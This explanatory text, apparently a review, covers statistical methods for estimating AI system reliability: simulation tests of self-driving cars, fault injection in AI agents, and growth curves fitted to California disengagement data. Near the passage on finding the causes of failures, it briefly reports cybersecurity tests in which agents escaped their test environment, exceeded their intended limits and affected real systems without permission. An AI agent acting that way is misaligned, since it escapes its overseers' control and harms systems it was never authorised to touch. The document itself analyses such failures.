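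Feng, Sun and colleagues later extended the method to more complex traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding simulated cars to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic, which tests the car's hardware without risking a collision with another car.

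### How well simulation matches reality

A fast simulation is useful only if its results carry over to a real car. In track tests by Fremont and colleagues (2020), 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation stayed safe. Most scenarios are safe in simulation, so even if only 6.7% of them turn out to be unsafe on the track, the simulator can miss many failures.

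Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 scenarios and 100 turn out unsafe. If the same percentages apply, about 63 of those 100 would also be unsafe on the track, as would about 60 of the 900 that looked safe in simulation. The simulator would have found only about half of the dangerous scenarios. A developer who track-tested only the 100 unsafe scenarios would miss the other half, so it is worth track-testing a random sample of the 900 as well.

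The percentages may also be imprecise, because they could come from small samples. For example, 5 out of 8 is 62.5%, and 14 out of 15 is 93.3%. If only 15 scenarios that were safe in simulation were tested on the track, the true share of such scenarios that are unsafe on the track could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

Newer evidence is also mixed. In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small-scale self-driving car with a simulated copy of it, using many distorted and adversarial images. They found that many results carried over between the two, but also found important differences that could make simulated tests misleading. Even if the simulation matched the small car perfectly, the comparison wouldn't show how a full-sized car behaves in traffic.

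Companies that test on public roads could narrow this gap. Whenever a test driver takes over, engineers could recreate the situation in the simulator and record whether the simulated car fails too. This would show how often the simulator misses a danger. To find out how often it raises a false alarm, they would also need to recreate a random sample of uneventful drives.

### Breaking the connections of an AI agent

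An AI agent may call a language model dozens of times during one task, and any reply can arrive late, damaged or not at all. Fault injection means causing such faults deliberately to see how the system responds. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a tool that intercepts the model's replies and alters them before the agent receives them, without changing the agent's code.

The tool can cause six kinds of fault: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off after 30% of its length, garbled characters, or the wrong format. Each fault can affect either the text or the instructions for using a tool, and can happen once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls, or on every call, which makes 48 combinations. Another 17 tests combine several faults or vary when the fault occurs.

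The main measure is the drop in the share of tasks that an agent completes on its first attempt. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* gives the average drop on a set of short programming tasks, in percentage points, for four agent systems running on four models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
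| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder passes work from planner to coder to debugger, so an early mistake can spoil every later step. The other three systems let agents debate, test or revise the work. AgentChaos reports that the systems rank in the same order with every model, and concludes that a system's design determines its robustness. Its figures support this only for MapCoder, which did worst with every model. EvoMAC did best of the four with Claude, but second worst with the other three models.

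A fifth system, Mini-SE, lost less than one point. Its tasks were different and harder, though, and an agent's score can't fall far if it completes few tasks to begin with.

Truncated replies caused the largest drops in performance, more than obvious faults such as server errors. Agents usually notice a server error and try again, but a reply that stops early can look complete, so they carry on with it. According to AgentChaos, existing diagnosis methods correctly identified truncated replies only 4.3% of the time. In a deployed agent's records, many of these failures would probably look like mistakes by the model.

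Other studies also find that agents struggle with faults that look normal. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups averaged between 4.2 and 5.2 out of 10 on four kinds of faulty data, but at least 8.6 on four kinds of tool failure. In preliminary experiments, *ChaosLLM* (2026) found that plausible but slightly wrong tool results often led to confident wrong answers. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) found that stronger models were not consistently more robust, but designs that check and revise their work neutralised over 40% of faults.

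None of these figures is a failure rate for normal use. According to the code page for IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the evaluation leaves out tasks in which the planned fault never occurred. The results therefore show how much damage a fault does once it happens, but not how often it happens. If truncation lowered an agent's success rate by 40 percentage points but affected only one task in 1,000, it would cause 0.04% of tasks to fail. The test settings don't show how often faults occur in normal use either. For example, Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of calls by default, which would affect 89% of tasks with ten calls.

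*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tries to use a more realistic mix of faults. It covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and matches its faults to those in 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public software projects. This is better than guessing the mix, but silent faults, which seem to do the most damage, are probably underrepresented because people are less likely to report them than faults that stop their work.

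An injected fault may also differ from a real one. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes tests that stop an agent's software at chosen points, and cautions that this is not equivalent to a power cut or a hardware failure, which can happen at any moment.

Operators of AI agents could use their logs to report how often each kind of fault occurs and how often agents complete the task anyway. Researchers could then estimate failure rates by weighting fault-injection results by the number of each kind of fault per 1,000 calls. They could also compare task success after natural faults with success after injected faults of the same kind. If agents completed 60% of tasks after an injected truncation but only 30% after a natural one, the tests would be too easy.

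## Estimating and predicting failure rates from repeated failures

A constant failure rate poorly describes a system that engineers keep changing. Repairs may lower the rate and new features may raise it, so an average over two years can be badly wrong for the final month. Statisticians therefore let the rate vary and estimate how it changes from the dates of the failures. One of the few public data sets that allow this for an AI system comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report their disengagements until the state changed its rules in April 2026.

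### The California disengagement records

The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Every company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements once a year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), along with each car's monthly autonomous miles.

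Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the two years from December 2017 to November 2019. Earlier reports gave only monthly totals, but from December 2017 companies had to give the date of each disengagement. In those two years 34 companies reported disengagements, and the researchers chose four that had tested extensively:

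| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 |

Zoox had the highest failure rate per mile, seven times Waymo's. Waymo had the most failures in total and Pony AI the fewest, but Waymo drove 28 times as far as Zoox. The rates may differ partly because the companies tested on different kinds of roads. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, and the data do not show how much of each company's mileage came from similar streets.

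### A rate that changes over time

Hong and colleagues used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which is a Poisson process whose rate can change from day to day. For car i on day t, the intensity is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles on that date. The reports gave only monthly mileage, so the researchers spread each month's miles evenly over its days. A car that did not drive has xᵢ(t) = 0 and adds nothing to the expected count.

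The rate λ₀(t) depends on the date, not the car's age. This suits software if the whole fleet runs much the same version. A car that joins in 2019 starts with the 2019 software, including all earlier repairs, whereas a new tyre starts with no wear.

Adding up the intensity over a period gives the expected number of disengagements. Suppose a car drives 1,000 miles in a month when the rate is 0.2 per thousand miles, and 3,000 miles in a month when it is 0.1. The expected number is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the chance of no disengagements in either month is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

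### Finding the curve that fits best

The records show when disengagements happened, but the rate behind them has to be estimated. Hong and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve under which the observed dates would have been most probable. For one car with disengagements at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the likelihood is

L = λᵢ(t₁) × λᵢ(t₂) × … × e^(−Λᵢ)

where Λᵢ is the expected number of disengagements for that car over the whole period. Raising the curve on days with disengagements increases the first factors, but raising it on any day when the car drove shrinks the last one. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the cars gives the likelihood for the company.

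If the failure rate λ is constant, the likelihood for n disengagements over M thousand miles is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λM), which is largest when λ = n/M. So the method gives the ordinary failure rate in this case. For Zoox, that is 58/97.78 = 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles.

A more flexible curve will always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the researchers needed a way to tell whether the improvement was worth the extra complexity. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

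AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × ln L

Suppose a car drives 1,000 miles in each of two months, with three disengagements in the first month and one in the second. A constant rate of 2 per month gives a likelihood of L = 2⁴ × e^(−4) = 0.29. Separate rates of 3 and 1 fit better, with L = 3³ × 1 × e^(−4) = 0.49. But a lower AIC is better, and the AIC is 4.5 for the single rate and 5.4 for the two rates, so four disengagements are not enough evidence that the rate fell.

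### Three standard curves and a flexible one

Hong and colleagues tried three of the many reliability growth curves that software engineers have developed. Each curve gives Λ₀(t), the expected number of disengagements by day t for a car that drives a thousand miles every day, and the curve's slope at day t is the rate λ₀(t).

| Curve | Λ₀(t) | Behaviour of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t) / θ₁ | Falls quickly, then ever more slowly |
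| Gompertz | θ₁ × (θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃) | Can rise before it falls towards zero |
| Weibull | θ₁ × (1 − e^(−θ₂t^θ₃)) | Falls towards zero, sometimes after a rise |

The analyst estimates the θs from the data. In the Musa–Okumoto curve, the failure rate equals θ₂ × e^(−θ₁Λ₀), so each expected failure lowers the rate by the same percentage. This fits the idea that engineers meet the most frequent faults first and that later repairs reduce the rate less. The total number of failures has no upper limit in this curve, but it does in the other two, as if the software contained a fixed number of faults that engineers would eventually remove.

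The fourth option was a spline, which joins several smooth pieces into one curve and can follow bends that the standard formulas can't. The researchers built it from pieces that never decrease, because a cumulative count can't go down, and used the AIC to choose how many pieces to include. To measure the spline's uncertainty, they gave each car a random weight, refitted the curve, and repeated this many times. The spread of the refitted curves gives a 95% band around the spline, and a standard curve that stays inside the band is consistent with the data.

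They also tested this check on simulated data for fleets of 50 to 1,000 cars. With more than 200 cars, the band contained the true curve about as often as it should, but with fewer it missed too often. Of the four companies, only Cruise had more than 200 cars, and Pony AI and Zoox each had fewer than 50.

### What the fitted curves show

| AIC (lower is better) | Musa–Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
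|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2769.8 | 2769.7 | 2770.6 | 2756.2 |
| Cruise | 2051.3 | 2047.4 | 2048.3 | 2046.1 |
| Pony AI | 499.8 | 504.6 | 498.7 | 479.7 |
| Zoox | 687.7 | 689.6 | 689.4 | 688.8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that self-driving cars became more reliable overall during the two years, but the strength of the evidence varies a great deal between companies.

Cruise has the clearest improvement. Its Gompertz curve falls from 0.23 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.05, a drop of 80%.

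For Waymo, the researchers describe a decline from about 0.1 to 0.05, but with their published parameters the rate starts at 0.076, rises to 0.094 after about eight months and then falls to 0.056. Among the standard curves, Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto fit the Waymo data almost equally well, with values that differ by less than 0.1. The spline fits much better than either.

Pony AI's disengagement rate appears to fall a hundredfold, from about 10 per thousand miles to 0.1. But every disengagement in its first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. The engineers may have greatly improved the software, or those two cars may have been doing a different kind of test.

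Zoox's disengagement rate shows no change. The best curve for its data is Musa–Okumoto with θ₁ = 0, which is a constant rate of 0.59. With 58 disengagements, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.77.

### Testing for differences between cars

The model so far treats all of a company's cars as equally reliable. To check this, Hong and colleagues multiplied each car's intensity by its own factor uᵢ:

λᵢ(t) = uᵢ × λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

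A car with uᵢ = 2 would disengage twice as often per mile as the average car. The factors follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 1, and the analyst estimates their variance. If the variance is zero, all the cars are alike. A likelihood ratio test compares the model's fit with and without the factors.

Zoox had the largest estimated variance, 0.02, which would mean that its cars typically differed from the average by about 14%. Even that estimate was compatible with no difference between its cars (p = 0.84), and the p-values for the other three companies were above 0.97. These p-values are about twice as high as they should be, because the standard test doesn't account for variance never being negative, but halving them wouldn't change the conclusion.

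Shared software would explain why the cars were so similar. But Cruise's cars averaged only half a disengagement each, so the test could easily miss moderate differences between them.

### Extra variation from month to month

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same records in 2026 with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements and miles for each month, and assumed that the rate changes by the same percentage every month:

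expected disengagements in month t = miles × e^(α + βt)

Each month the rate is multiplied by e^β, so a negative β means improvement.

They also measured overdispersion, which is more variation in the counts than a Poisson process would produce. In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean. Suppose a model predicts 9 disengagements a month, close to Waymo's average, and the actual counts in four months are 4, 15, 6 and 11. The squared errors are 25, 36, 9 and 4. Dividing each by 9 and averaging gives about 2, so the variance is about twice what a Poisson process would produce. With real data, the analyst takes the average by dividing by slightly less than the number of months, because the model's parameters were estimated from the same counts.

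Ignoring overdispersion makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Pan and colleagues corrected for it by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the dispersion. Their results, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the corrected standard errors, are:

| Company | Dispersion | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
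| Pony AI | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

A fall of 7% a month compounds to about 81% between the first month and the last. The Gompertz curve for Cruise, a quite different model, gives almost the same figure, 80%.

With the correction, Waymo's data are compatible with no change in the rate. Without it, the interval runs from −4.2% to +0.1%, which could be reported as a small improvement. Pan and colleagues say Waymo should keep monitoring the rate and not report progress. But the corrected interval also includes a fall of 5% a month, which would nearly halve the rate in a year, so the result doesn't show that Waymo had stopped improving.

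The overdispersion here is consistent with finding no differences between cars, because the extra variation is between months, with some months bad for much of the fleet at once. Pan and colleagues suggest that changes in the fleet or in the mix of routes might explain it. Judged by AIC, the spline fits much better than the standard curves only for Waymo and Pony AI, the two companies with the most overdispersion. Some of their extra variation is therefore probably a real rise and fall in the failure rate, which a steady monthly trend can't capture. The dates of software releases and new routes would help researchers find the cause.

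### From a fitted curve to a prediction

To predict future disengagements, an analyst extends the curve beyond the data and multiplies the predicted rate by the planned mileage. For the 90 days after November 2019, Cruise's Gompertz curve gives an average rate of 0.040 disengagements per thousand miles. If Cruise had planned to drive 100,000 miles in that time, the forecast would have been 4 disengagements, compared with 12 using the company's two-year average rate of 0.12 per thousand miles.

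Even if the curve were exactly right, chance alone could put the count anywhere from 1 to 8. Uncertainty about the curve and overdispersion both widen this range.

Forecasts far ahead depend mostly on the choice of curve. Cruise's Gompertz curve predicts roughly one disengagement per million miles by November 2022, three years after the data end. A Musa–Okumoto curve with the same rates at the start and end of the two years of data would predict about one per 47,000 miles, a rate more than 20 times higher.

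A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. Hong and colleagues compared the expected and observed numbers of disengagements over the same two years they had used to fit the curves. For a stricter check, an analyst could fit each curve to the first 18 months, predict the number of disengagements in the last six from the miles the cars actually drove, and compare that with the observed number. Using the actual miles separates errors in the failure rate from errors in guessing how far the cars would drive. The analyst must also choose the curve before looking at the last six months, or the test will overstate the curve's accuracy.

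Overdispersion also affects how strongly a missed forecast counts against the curve. Suppose the forecast for the six months is 30 disengagements and the cars have 45. Under a plain Poisson process, 45 is 2.7 standard deviations above the forecast, which is strong evidence against the curve. With Waymo's dispersion of 2.03, it is only 1.9 standard deviations above, and the curve might still be adequate. One test period is rarely enough, so it is better to repeat the test from several starting dates and compare the results with a simple baseline, such as the rate over the previous six months.

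### What makes predictions fail

**Software updates.** A new software release can make the failure rate jump, and a smooth growth curve fitted to earlier releases can't be used to predict that jump.

**New routes.** Suppose a car disengages 0.05 times per thousand miles on motorways and 0.5 times in city centres. If city driving rises from 10% to 30% of its mileage, the overall rate rises from 0.095 to 0.185. The curve would show reliability falling, even though the car is just as reliable as before on each kind of road. A company could also create a misleading improvement by moving its tests to easier roads.

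The failure rate in the Gompertz and Weibull curves approaches zero because the total number of failures is finite. That may be realistic for a program with a fixed set of coding mistakes, but it is less plausible for a system that learns from examples, because retraining can create new errors while removing old ones, and some scenes are ambiguous even to people. An analyst can allow for this by adding a constant to the curve as a minimum rate. If 0.03 disengagements per 1,000 miles of Cruise's final rate were permanent, the forecast for November 2022 would be about one disengagement per 33,000 miles instead of one per million. It is hard to estimate the minimum from these data because the rate had not levelled off by the end of the two years.

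### Whether there are enough data to choose a curve

Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, argues in Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* that there are too few data to be confident that any of these models consistently predicts better than the others. A standard 1987 textbook discussed 18 models, and a 2021 paper still listed 16. Nearly all the data behind them come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, when the organisations paying for software also paid for research on it. According to Jones, researchers now mostly make small changes to existing models and fit them to a few tiny data sets.

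The California results largely support him. Three different standard curves performed best for the four companies, and two of them did almost equally well on Waymo's data. These results would give a company little help in choosing a curve for its next product.

The spline partly solves this problem, because it describes past disengagements without requiring anyone to choose a formula. But it gives little guidance about the future, since the data don't determine how it should continue after the last disengagement. Zhao, Robu and colleagues used another partial solution on Waymo's disengagements, correcting each model for its own past errors. This works only while the errors keep the same pattern. Neither method removes the need for more failure data from more systems, which Jones asks for. He has gathered in one place the public data sets he could find, so that others can at least test their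 models on all of them.

### What a disengagement measures

Whether a test driver disengages the system depends on the driver's judgement as well as the car's behaviour. Suppose two companies test identical cars, and each car meets 100 situations in 100,000 miles where a driver might take over. If one company's drivers take over in half of them and the other's in a tenth, the first company will report five times as many disengagements per mile. A company's disengagement rate may also fall because its software has improved or because its drivers have come to trust it.

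Companies probably also interpreted the rule differently. The regulation covered takeovers that safe operation "requires", which left companies to decide when a takeover had been necessary. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the same rule more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The sevenfold gap between Zoox and Waymo therefore doesn't show which is safer. Trends within one company are more informative, if its instructions to drivers stay the same.

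Pan and colleagues point out that disengagement records miss hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over. For example, if a car passes too close to a cyclist and the driver reacts too late to take over, no disengagement is recorded. Companies could estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of drives without a disengagement.

The reports also reveal little about how a car behaves without a driver. Cruise's rate of takeovers by test drivers had fallen steeply by the end of 2019. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise lost its permit to operate without a driver and never regained it. A count of takeovers could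 hardly have predicted what a driverless car would do after a collision.

The reports also covered less of the companies' driving as they moved from testing to commercial service, because cars operating under a deployment permit were exempt. Companies drove about 9 million test miles combined in the year to November 2025. According to the State Assembly, Waymo drove a total of 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

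### What California requires now

The DMV ended disengagement reporting on 28 April 2026, when the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) took effect. It had concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and the industry had opposed extending them. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead:

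| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within 5 days, and monthly | Within 5 days, and monthly | Within 5 days, and monthly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures in which a person took over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that don't |
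| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |

Monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

An immobilisation happens when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. According to the California State Assembly, these stops had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from news reports and social media. The new reports must include how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. In 2023, activists disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Researchers will need to separate out stops like these, which aren't the software's fault, before calculating a failure rate.

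A hard-braking event occurs when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can detect this, so counting these events depends much less on human judgement than counting disengagements. Braking is also relevant to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But the rule applies only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more, so it leaves out slower city streets. Hard braking can also be the right response to a child running into the road.

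System failure reports are the closest replacement for disengagement reports, but they cover fewer events. A company must report a takeover only if a malfunction prevented the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. This excludes routine takeovers, which is an improvement. But it may also exclude the failures that are perhaps most important to count for an AI system, in which nothing malfunctions but the software makes a bad decision, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist it misjudged.

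The change also means that researchers can't extend a curve fitted to disengagements with counts of system failures, because a drop in 2026 could come entirely from the new definition. But the new rules require commercial services as well as test fleets to report mileage. If the DMV publishes these reports, researchers will be able to calculate immobilisations per mile for cars that carry paying passengers, which they couldn't do under the old rules.

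California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) records the date, time and place of each failure and its causes, chosen from a list of nine, such as a software issue or the weather. It has no column for the software version or the individual car, although its notes mention the vehicle identification number. Without that number, nobody could repeat the test for differences between cars.

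If failure and mileage reports included the software version, researchers could compare the failure rate before and after each release. Now they have to fit a smooth curve across both periods. They would still need many failures to detect a change. If a car fleet had 20 failures in the 200,000 miles before a release and 10 in the 200,000 miles after it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

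## Finding the causes of failures in the records

A failure rate shows how often a system fails but not why, and engineers usually need to know why before they can repair it. The cause can be ambiguous. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have broken, but changing the document store, the model or the technician's instructions might have prevented the mistake.

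It helps to separate three questions, because they need different data:

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| What kind of failure was it? | A description of each failure |
| Which conditions go with failure? | The conditions during failures and during uneventful use |
| What would have prevented it? | An experiment, or failure rates before and after a repair |

The AI Incident Database and similar collections contain only descriptions, so they can show what kinds of failure occur but not which conditions make them more likely.

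### Sorting written reports by cause

Cause coding turns written reports into data by assigning each report one or more causes from a defined list. Hong and colleagues examined incidents whose typical causes included prediction errors, poor data, biased models and adversarial attacks. They group all causes under the operating environment, the data and the model, but these groups overlap. If a car misreads a rare road sign, the person coding the report could blame the unusual sign, the training data that lacked it, or the model that failed to generalise.

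The cause recorded for a disengagement depends on the categories a study uses. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that California did not provide a list of causes, so researchers made their own. Some sorted disengagements by whether the car or the test driver started them, and others by the part of the system that failed. If a car overlooks a cyclist and the driver takes over, the first kind of study would record a manual disengagement and the second a perception failure.

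Boggs and colleagues, whose study Song and colleagues cite, attributed 89% of disengagements to the system itself: 35% to planning, 26% to hardware and software, 21% to perception and 7% to control. Planning is the largest category, but perception also depends on hardware and software, and merging those two would create a larger category of 47%. An engineer who saw only the merged version might work on the wrong part of the car.

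Coders also have to agree with each other. The usual check is for two people to code the same reports separately, and then to correct their agreement for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. Correcting for chance matters most when one category is very common. Two coders who each labelled a random 89% of reports "system" without reading them would agree on about 80% of all reports. Coders who used the label equally often and agreed on 84% of reports would therefore have a kappa of only 0.18. With the four system categories above and a fifth for everything else, chance agreement drops to 25%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.79.

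Coders can reach high agreement when the definitions are clear. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a list of 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 records of systems in which several AI agents work together. Cemri and colleagues, who developed MAST, reported a kappa of 0.88 between expert coders. This agreement shows that the coders applied the definitions in the same way, but not that they found the true causes. If a company wrongly blames the weather in its report, both coders will probably record weather as the cause.

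Many failures have more than one cause. Song and colleagues cite an investigation of 2,000 ordinary road crashes that found several causes in half of them. Pan and colleagues therefore look for causes at four levels: the components, the agent's cycle of acting and checking, its conduct, and the network and oversight around it. They apply this to cybersecurity tests in which agents found a route out of the test environment, carried on past their intended limits and affected real systems without permission, while oversight was weak. A coder who could record only one cause might choose the escape route, and the weak oversight would not appear in the data.

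### Comparing failures with uneventful use

Descriptions of failures alone can't show which conditions make failure more likely. If 60% of a delivery robot's failures happen in rain, failure is more likely in rain only if less than 60% of its trips happen in rain.

Operators don't have to record the conditions of every trip, because a random sample of uneventful ones is enough. Suppose it was raining during 60 of 100 failures but during only 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen trips without a failure. The odds of failure are then six times as high in rain:

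(60 / 40) / (200 / 800) = 6

Epidemiologists call this a case-control study and use it for rare diseases because most of the work goes into the few cases that matter. It suits rare AI failures for the same reason.

Crash reports show what can go wrong, but they omit the cases that ended without a crash. Song and colleagues turned 168 reports of self-driving crashes in California into sequences of events. A disengagement appeared in 24% of the sequences, and the next event was a collision 68% of the time. That 68% covers only disengagements that appear in crash reports. A study they cite found that only 0.8% of disengagements from 2014 to 2016 led to a crash. Some drivers probably took over because a collision was already likely, in which case the danger caused the disengagement.

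Even with good records of uneventful use, a factor associated with failures may not be their cause. Wang and Li, also cited by Song and colleagues, found fewer disengagements among cars with more than five radar sensors. More radar may well help, but the routes could also explain the difference, because each company chooses both its sensors and its routes. Waymo tested mainly in Santa Clara County, while Cruise tested in San Francisco. The route is therefore a possible confounder, something that affects the failure rate and also differs between the groups being compared.

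Suppose that radar makes no difference at all, and that every car disengages 0.1 times per 1,000 miles in suburbs and once per 1,000 miles in the city:

| | Suburban miles | City miles | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with six radars | 90,000 | 10,000 | 19 |
| Cars with four radars | 10,000 | 90,000 | 91 |

The cars with four radars have almost five times as many disengagements over the same distance, only because of where they drive. Comparing the cars separately in suburbs and in the city removes the difference. This comparison works only if the records include the route and both kinds of car have driven on both kinds of road.

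Differences in users and software versions can also lead to wrong conclusions about what causes failures. If a company releases a new version of its chatbot first to paying customers, who ask harder questions, the new version will look less reliable than it is. If the company replaces the model and the document store on the same day, it can't tell from the failure rates alone which change affected reliability.

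### Separating disturbances from the system's response

Hong and colleagues propose a model that separates how often a system meets trouble from how well it copes. Disturbances of type j, such as unfamiliar objects or noisy data, arrive at a rate λⱼ, and each becomes a failure with probability pⱼ. The failure rate is the sum over all types:

failure rate = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + λ₃p₃ + …

The arrival rates depend on outside conditions, such as the weather or the number of attackers, while the probabilities depend on traits of the system, such as how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs and tolerates noise.

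Suppose a warehouse robot meets 20 unfamiliar objects per 1,000 hours and fails on 5% of them. It also receives 100 noisy inputs and fails on 0.2% of those. It will have

20 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.002 = 1.2

failures per 1,000 hours. Halving the probability of failing on an unfamiliar object would lower the total to 0.7, whereas halving the probability for noisy inputs would lower it only to 1.1. The engineers should start with unfamiliar objects, even though noisy inputs are five times as common.

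This calculation requires a record of the disturbances that the robot handled successfully. If the log contains only failures, the engineers see one failure involving an unfamiliar object per 1,000 hours. The robot could have met 20 such objects in that time with a 5% chance of failing on each, 100 with a 1% chance, or 2 with a 50% chance. Collecting more failures would improve the estimate of λ × p, but the engineers still couldn't estimate λ and p separately.

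The difference matters when the robot moves to a new warehouse. If it encounters 50 unfamiliar objects per 1,000 hours there, it would have 2.5 such failures in that time with a p of 5%, but 25 with a p of 50%.

Engineers can estimate λ and p from different sources. For λ, they can count the unfamiliar objects in field logs, even if the robot never fails. For p, the probability of failure, they can test the robot with unfamiliar objects similar to those in the warehouse. Measuring a probability of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 trials.

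The log must also include disturbances that caused no failure. Suppose engineers investigate every failure, but the robot's software detects only half of the unfamiliar objects it handles successfully. They would record about 10.5 objects instead of 20 and estimate p at 9.5% instead of 5%. The estimated failure rate would still be right for the current warehouse, but the engineers would think the robot handles unfamiliar objects much worse than it does.

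The formula also treats each type of disturbance separately, although a noisy image of an unfamiliar object may be far more dangerous than either problem alone. Hong and colleagues see such interactions as a subject for further research. If logs recorded the time of every disturbance, researchers could see which ones coincide.

### Errors that spread between modules

A self-driving car's perception system has several modules, and an error in one can cause an error in the next. In *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024), Fenglian Pan and colleagues studied this in a driving simulator. One module detects objects in camera images, and another detects them in three dimensions with laser measurements. A third, the localisation module, combines the results to locate the objects.

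The researchers injected errors into chosen modules at set times and with set probabilities. Zheng and colleagues, whose repository includes the data, describe seven 20-second scenarios. One had clear weather throughout. Three imitated constant snow, rain or fog, and three imitated the same weather with errors injected only in the second half. The simulator logged the time of every missed detection and localisation error.

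Their model adds two intensities for each module. A module's own intensity covers the errors it would make with good input, and the triggered intensity covers those caused by errors in other modules. For a localisation module that receives data from two detectors, one version is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where λ₀ is the module's own error rate and the sum runs over all earlier detection errors, at times tᵢ. Each detection error causes α extra localisation errors on average, and β sets how quickly its influence fades. It fades because new images keep replacing the old ones.

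*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data with known answers. The localisation module made 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time. Each of the two detectors made 0.2, and every detection error caused 0.3 localisation errors on average. The total rate of localisation errors was therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and about 19% of them came from the detectors. Using only the times of the errors, the method estimated the localisation module's own error rate as 0.48 and the average number of localisation errors caused by each detection error as just under 0.30.

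The method can estimate this share but cannot identify which errors belong to it. When β is also 0.3, a localisation error right after a single detection error has only about a 15% chance of having been caused by it.

The 2024 model predicted the number of errors better than Poisson models that treat each module as independent. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for a camera system in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*. They fitted both kinds of model to the first nine units of time and predicted the missed detections in the tenth. Modelling the spread of errors reduced the average prediction error by 15% for images distorted by raindrops, 54% for noisy images and 34% for damaged ones.

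The 2026 study used runs of 200 seconds. The new model predicted about as well as the independent models in constant weather, and clearly better in intermittent snow, rain or fog.

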